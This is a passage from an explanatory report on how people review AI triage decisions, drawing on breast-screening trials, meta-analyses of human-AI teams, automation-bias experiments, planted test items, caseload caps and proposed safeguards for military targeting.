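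Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this in their analysis. The software had also scored the control scans, so they could adjust for whether a scan was labelled "normal" and for which radiologists had read it. The analysis gave the most weight to pairs of readers who worked both with and without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
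| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The higher detection rate is fairly credible. The 204 cancers found after alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0, and can be counted without a statistical model. The claim that recalls did not increase depends much more on the adjustment, which changed the AI group's recall rate from clearly higher than the comparison group's to slightly lower. Several checks supported the method, including a test that found almost no effect where none should exist. Still, no adjustment can fully correct for cases in which a radiologist switched software because something about a scan looked odd.

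PRAIM's published results also don't include data on interval cancers, so they don't yet show what screening missed. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw. Some of those rejections spared women needless tests, and others may have been mistakes. Eisemann and colleagues plan to distinguish between the two after two to three years of follow-up.

### Cancers that might never have caused harm

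Screening can find a cancer that would never have made the woman ill. This is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or other treatment she didn't need. Because the biopsy does show cancer, it counts as a success in the usual measures of accuracy rather than a false positive.

The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. In PRAIM, these made up about 60% of the extra cancers found (one per 1,000 women), and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The MASAI figures look better because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. However, low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100, and some of those may also have been harmless.

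The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, over the next two years. It therefore had 65 more diagnoses overall, although the two groups should have had nearly equal numbers of tumours. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. The rest are either cancers that later screenings will find in the control group or cancers that would never have caused symptoms. If the control group's total catches up over the next few screening rounds, AI mainly made diagnoses earlier, which is the purpose of screening.

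The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But every harmless cancer found at screening raises that percentage, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that women are better off.

### Experienced readers and one kind of machine

Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 14 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging. The trial used a single AI system, one type of mammography machine and one reading centre. Less experienced radiologists might do worse when they are the only person to read a scan. A larger trial in the United Kingdom, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is testing whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

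A new version of the software can also perform differently from the one tested in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one program. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening.

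MASAI could not test whether radiologists lose skill when they rely on AI. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions. A programme that used AI for every scan would end this unaided practice. It might also make training harder. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the trial, and under that rule about 93% of scans would be closed to beginners, who now learn by reading alongside a colleague. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage over-reliance on AI in future.

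### A tumour does not try to score low

The trial's success depended on conditions that many security agencies lack. Mammograms are standard images taken from the same angles, and tumours don't change their appearance to avoid detection. A drug smuggler who learns that paying cash for a late ticket attracts attention can pay by card and book early. If he also learns that low-scoring passengers get less scrutiny, he knows he can avoid reviewers by keeping his score low.

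Scores can drift even when nobody tries to deceive the software. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system on current scans at 12 sites in England's health service without letting it affect care. The scores were distributed differently from those for the older scans, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. Screening programmes can recalibrate because they later learn which women had cancer. An agency whose opponents keep adapting would need to recalibrate more often, with fewer confirmed cases to guide it.

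Radiologists also soon find out from follow-up tests whether a woman they recalled has cancer. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may have helped the radiologists learn to work with the AI during the trial. In contrast, staff in some European passenger units seldom hear how their cases ended.

Measuring misses would also be much harder in a security centre. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women. If one alert in 10,000 were real and analysts missed a tenth of the real ones, the centre would have to process 17.5 million alerts to accumulate that many misses. It would also have to discover each miss, and a competent spy or intruder may leave no visible signs for years.

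An agency could still use a score to decide how many people review an item, provided it had enough staff for one person to look at each. Sending a random share of the low-scoring items to a second reviewer would also help. An opponent who had learned to score low could then not count on having only one reviewer, and the agency would see some of what its first reviewers miss.

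## Experiments on human reviewers and on workflow design

The breast-screening trials compared whole workflows, so they can't show which feature caused the difference in results. Smaller experiments can change one feature at a time, such as whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer before or after forming a view. Most of these experiments use volunteers, short sessions and questions with known answers, so they are better evidence of how people react to a design than of how much it would help a working analyst.

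### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

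People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as most triage reviewers do. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19), though that could be chance.

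Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the studies shows both patterns, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
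| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, reviewers will be worst at catching the AI's mistakes on tasks they do badly, which are also the tasks where an organisation has most reason to buy it.

An organisation may still have good reason to keep its reviewers when the software is more accurate. Every mistake counts equally towards average accuracy, but a reviewer who adds several trivial errors and prevents one wrongful arrest may be well worth having. The law may also forbid leaving the decision to software, as it does in Europe for decisions about airline passengers. The useful comparison is then between people working with AI and people working alone, and AI usually helps.

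Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so the loss might have been disappearing as AI improved. Newer evidence suggests that it persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

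The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Without the most unusual of them, it shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. Because peer review takes time, even this analysis mostly can't cover the newest models.

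A randomised trial with 70 clinicians fits the same pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised GPT that gave its own diagnosis and then compared it in writing with the clinician's. According to the abstract of *From Tool to Teammate*, an account of the same trial, clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

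### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. If she commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's, she can compare the two.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals, then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

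| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first were right more than three times as often as people who saw its suggestion immediately, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not rise, and participants who had to think first rejected some good advice along with the bad. The figures imply that when the suggestion was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time if it appeared immediately and about 67% of the time if they had to think first.

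That can still be worthwhile in triage. A reviewer who overrides the AI's verdict that an alert is harmless may catch an intruder, and if the AI was right, the only harm is an unnecessary investigation. Overriding a verdict of "malicious" is riskier because it could let an intruder through, so an organisation could reserve the extra step for alerts that the AI recommends closing.

The experiment supports making people think, but it doesn't show that recording a first judgement works better than the other two designs, because the three did not differ significantly. Participants found these designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. An organisation that chooses software by staff preference may therefore end up with the version that misleads its staff most. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the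 designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only for participants who enjoyed demanding mental work.

In the clinicians' trial, the order made no significant difference, though clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored slightly higher. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI often repeated the clinician's ideas when it answered second, even though it was told to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. A workflow meant to produce two independent opinions therefore has to keep each from influencing the other. The software can produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's, and withhold it until the reviewer has committed to hers.

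Order also matters for summaries, which many analysts will read in place of the originals. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their meaning, so that praise for a camera's picture quality became a complaint. Summaries influenced people more when shown before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when a summary had influenced them more.

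Choosing a dog leash is very different from judging whether a brigade will move, but the result is still a reason for an analyst to read at least the most important source reports before the summary, and not to rely on her own impression of how much the summary swayed her.

A first judgement can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident participants were in their first answer, the less often they switched to the AI's answer when the two differed. This held after controlling for which answer was correct. The analysis covered only 27 people and was not planned in advance. If the pattern holds more widely, recording a judgement before seeing the AI's will help reviewers whose confidence matches their accuracy but entrench the mistakes of others.

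The main drawback of having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output is the time it takes. An intelligence analyst can write down a probability in a minute, but a security analyst who must investigate an alert before seeing the agent's draft has already done the work the agent was supposed to save. The German breast-screening programme used a less time-consuming arrangement, in which the software interrupts only when a radiologist has cleared a scan that the software classified as highly suspicious.

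### Explanations and confidence scores

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The two results are compatible, because people who trust an AI more accurate than they are will do better on average even if they never notice its mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, says that explanations can make people accept right and wrong advice alike, although designers often hope they will let reviewers spot faulty reasoning.

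An explanation is more likely to help if it reduces the work of checking, as the screenshots did for the university's security analysts. *Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile. An organisation can make checking more worthwhile, for example by not penalising analysts who close fewer tickets because they opened the evidence.

Confidence scores have a similar problem. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, two conditions showed the AI's suggestion immediately, and one of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. Participants did no better with that warning than without it. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated a worse case, in which analysts see uncorrected scores and escalate only alerts above 70%, and this raised the number of missed attacks. The strict cut-off was almost certain to have that effect, and the researchers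 wrote it into the simulation. The result therefore illustrates the danger but doesn't show how often real analysts behave that way.

### Experience, training and feedback

Telling reviewers about automation bias is the simplest remedy. Knowing more about AI should also help, though the bias may not fall steadily as knowledge grows. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national-security setting. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most.

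The participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their knowledge instead of assigning some of them to a course, so the study can't show what training does. It does suggest that a half-day introduction to AI could give a sceptical officer just enough knowledge to trust it too much, and that an agency should test its staff after a course as well as count who attended. Experience in the job doesn't guarantee skill either, since the passport officers were no better than students at matching faces.

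People may most need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session with about 30 questions and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants the right answers.

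Feedback seemed to change the value of explanations. When people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination did better (g = 0.30), although the interval around that estimate includes zero. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn when an explanation indicates a reliable answer. If so, the meta-analysis partly measured how people perform with an AI they have just started using. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

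Triage makes this kind of learning difficult because reviewers hear about their false alarms far more often than about their misses, which could teach them to dismiss too much. An organisation that wants balanced feedback has to create it, for instance by following up on a sample of dismissed cases.

### Handing the uncertain cases to people

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and the person made the final decision. An alternative is to divide the work by difficulty: the software decides the items for which it has high confidence and passes the rest to a person, who then has more time for each.

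Suppose the software classifies 90% of items with high confidence and gets 1% of those wrong, but gets 30% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.9%. If a reviewer takes over the uncertain 10% and gets 15% of them wrong, the overall rate falls to 2.4%. But those items may be blurred or ambiguous for everyone. If the reviewer also gets 30% of them wrong, the organisation has paid for her time without reducing errors. She also never sees the software's high-confidence errors, which a clever opponent would try to exploit to avoid detection.

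Evidence for assigning people and AI separate parts of a task in advance is promising but limited. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three such experiments, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis included more and found better results where people and AI divided the labour, though the researchers warn that those experiments may have differed in other respects.

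Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to triage, a program that learned when to accept an AI's reading of a mammogram and when to leave the scan to clinicians. On past scans from the UK screening programme, it cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading, missed no more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' work by 66%. Because the clinicians had already read those scans in their normal work, the study doesn't show how they would perform if they received only difficult scans.

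### Planted test items

People often overlook things they rarely see. Searchers who almost always find nothing get used to giving up early. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a later session with only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, radiologists missed 12%.

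AI triage should reduce this problem for the items it flags. In the opening example, it raises the share of real items from one in 1,000 to about one in 22. But real items are still rare enough to dull reviewers' attention, and the organisation can't tell from ordinary work how many of them a reviewer dismisses.

Airport security software routinely inserts fake images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted the fake. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and the results provide a miss rate for each screener.

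An organisation could plant test items among alerts or tips in the same way. If a reviewer catches about 90% of real items, roughly 35 planted ones are enough to measure her rate to within ten percentage points. At two a day, the test would take about 18 working days and 20 minutes of her time each day. Some of the planted items should carry a wrong AI verdict of "harmless", as in the Microsoft trial, because real errors of this kind are too rare to show whether she would catch one.

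Planting known examples at the start of the process also tests the machine. Suppose a database fault makes the machine miss half of all real items. If staff plant ten known examples a day, it will miss about five on the first day, compared with the usual one every two days.

Staff can only plant fake threats of kinds they already know about, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Someone must also make sure that a planted tip never leads to a police visit or enters the software's training data. In child protection, inventing a family would be easy, but reviewing the fake case could take time that a real child needed. Researchers have tested the effect of rarity directly, but it is still unknown whether planted items improve decisions about security alerts or intelligence reports.

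### Limits on caseload

A reviewer with too many cases will eventually approve them as a formality. Talbert mentions reports, which he notes are politically contested, that operators of Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, spent little time on each target it proposed. The obvious protection is a cap on the number of cases per reviewer.

US federal rules already limit laboratory technicians to examining 100 cervical smear slides by ordinary microscope in 24 hours, and a technician who examines all 100 must spread them over at least eight hours. For AI triage, caps on reviewers' workload are only a proposal. The argument for them is based on what is known about fatigue, which doesn't determine a specific limit.

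A cap also needs a rule for flags that exceed it. In the opening example, five people share 209 flags a day. If each may review only 30, they finish 150 and leave 59. If no one ever reviews those 59, the cap has in effect raised the threshold, and the unreviewed items now include some that the machine flagged as suspicious. Reviewing all 209 under the cap would take seven people. Managers who adopt a cap without hiring anyone are choosing to have fewer items read more carefully. That may be right, but they should make the choice openly.

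### Checking the unreviewed remainder

Of the designs above, only planting examples at the start helps with items that no reviewer sees. In the opening example, about 9,791 items a day go unflagged, and on average one real item is among them every two days. The simplest check is to have someone read a random sample of the unflagged items.

If staff read 100 items a day, they can expect to find a real one about once every 196 days, since 100/9,791 × 0.5 is about 0.005 a day. At ten minutes an item, each discovery takes nearly 3,300 hours of work. These figures assume that staff recognise every real item they read. Only about one item in 20,000 is real, a far lower rate than in any of the experiments on rare targets, so staff could easily miss one. If they missed 30% of them, a discovery would take about 280 days.

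The sample is more useful for measuring what the machine misses than for catching anyone. Each real item found in it stands for about 98 that went unread. If the sample turns up no real items in 196 days, the organisation can say with 95% confidence only that the machine misses fewer than about 1.5 real items a day, and so catches at least 85% of them. The organisation would have to read several times as many items to confirm a catch rate of 95%.

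Random checks are also slow to reveal a fault. If the machine began to miss half of all real items, a random sample of 100 a day would reveal the first missed item after about 20 days, by which time the machine would have missed roughly 100.

Targeted checks find more because they look where misses are likely. Suppose half of the missed items are among the 500 that scored just below the threshold. Reading 100 of those 500 each day would find a real item about every 20 days, ten times as often as a random sample of the same size. Other good places to look are:

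- items with missing data, which a program may treat as a clean record
- items on which a second program, built differently, disagrees with the first
- sources, languages or types of case that are new to the system
- dismissed cases that come back, such as a family about whom someone calls again

But targeted checks only cover the weaknesses that someone has thought of. An intruder who has learned to get a low score will be near the bottom of the list, where only a random sample can find him. An opponent can also fill the top of the list with decoys. Talbert describes reports of Chinese military exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons. In a review queue, convincing false positives leave less time for everything else, and a team that checks only near the threshold may not notice which items they displace.

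The laboratory rules for cervical smears combine both approaches. Before reporting results, a laboratory must have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. In the opening example, checking 10% would mean reading 979 items a day, nearly five times the work of reviewing the flags. Few organisations that adopt triage to save labour will agree to that, and with a smaller budget for checking they have to choose how to divide it. If they spend most of it on targeted checks, they should keep some random ones and record the results separately, because a high rate of missed items near the threshold is weak evidence about the rest of the unflagged items.

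The figures in this example follow from arithmetic, and the laboratory rule shows that such checks are workable. Neither shows how many misses a given mix of checks would catch in a security centre or intelligence agency.

### Talbert's safeguards

Talbert proposes three safeguards for military targeting, where the consequential decision is a strike. He reports no test of any of them.

Talbert would have one person find the target and another authorise the strike. He notes that US practice already resembles this, and that smaller units could use a short pause or a second check instead. A separate approver is useful to the extent that she has her own grounds for deciding. If she receives only one target and one recommendation, she can do little more than the supervisor who approved the match to Robert Williams. She would be a better safeguard if she could see the underlying images and the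 candidates that the system ranked lower. Talbert acknowledges that dividing the roles also requires more staff and time.

His proposal to hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement comes closest to something researchers have tested, but the analyst would still see the AI's recommendation from the start. Buçinca and colleagues had people choose before they saw any recommendation. The Microsoft trial suggests that a verdict and its reasoning can cause much of the harm, since they made analysts much more likely to accept a wrong "harmless" label. Hiding both the recommendation and the score is the stronger version, if time allows. If it doesn't, hiding only the score is easy, but the experiments give little reason to expect much from it.

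Talbert would also require the person who authorises a strike to write one sentence explaining why this target meets the criteria now. If she couldn't, the strike would have to be delayed. The sentence would give investigators something to examine later, and writing it may slow her down at a useful moment. But she would have to give only reasons in favour of the strike, and she could often copy one from the AI's explanation. Talbert himself worries that people under pressure will turn the safeguards into a ritual.

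It might work better to ask the approver to write down the most plausible innocent explanation for what the sensors show, and why she rejects it. Buçinca and colleagues list asking the person to explicitly rule out an alternative among the techniques doctors have used to avoid hasty diagnoses, and *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions which prompt people to reason about an AI's answer help them notice flawed claims. Writing this explanation would take a little longer than Talbert's sentence, but she could not answer by repeating the recommendation.

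Software design can undermine human review. Talbert points out that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, approval becomes the default. He wants the two to be equally easy, with quick access to the evidence. An agency can compare the effort each takes by counting clicks, without running an experiment.
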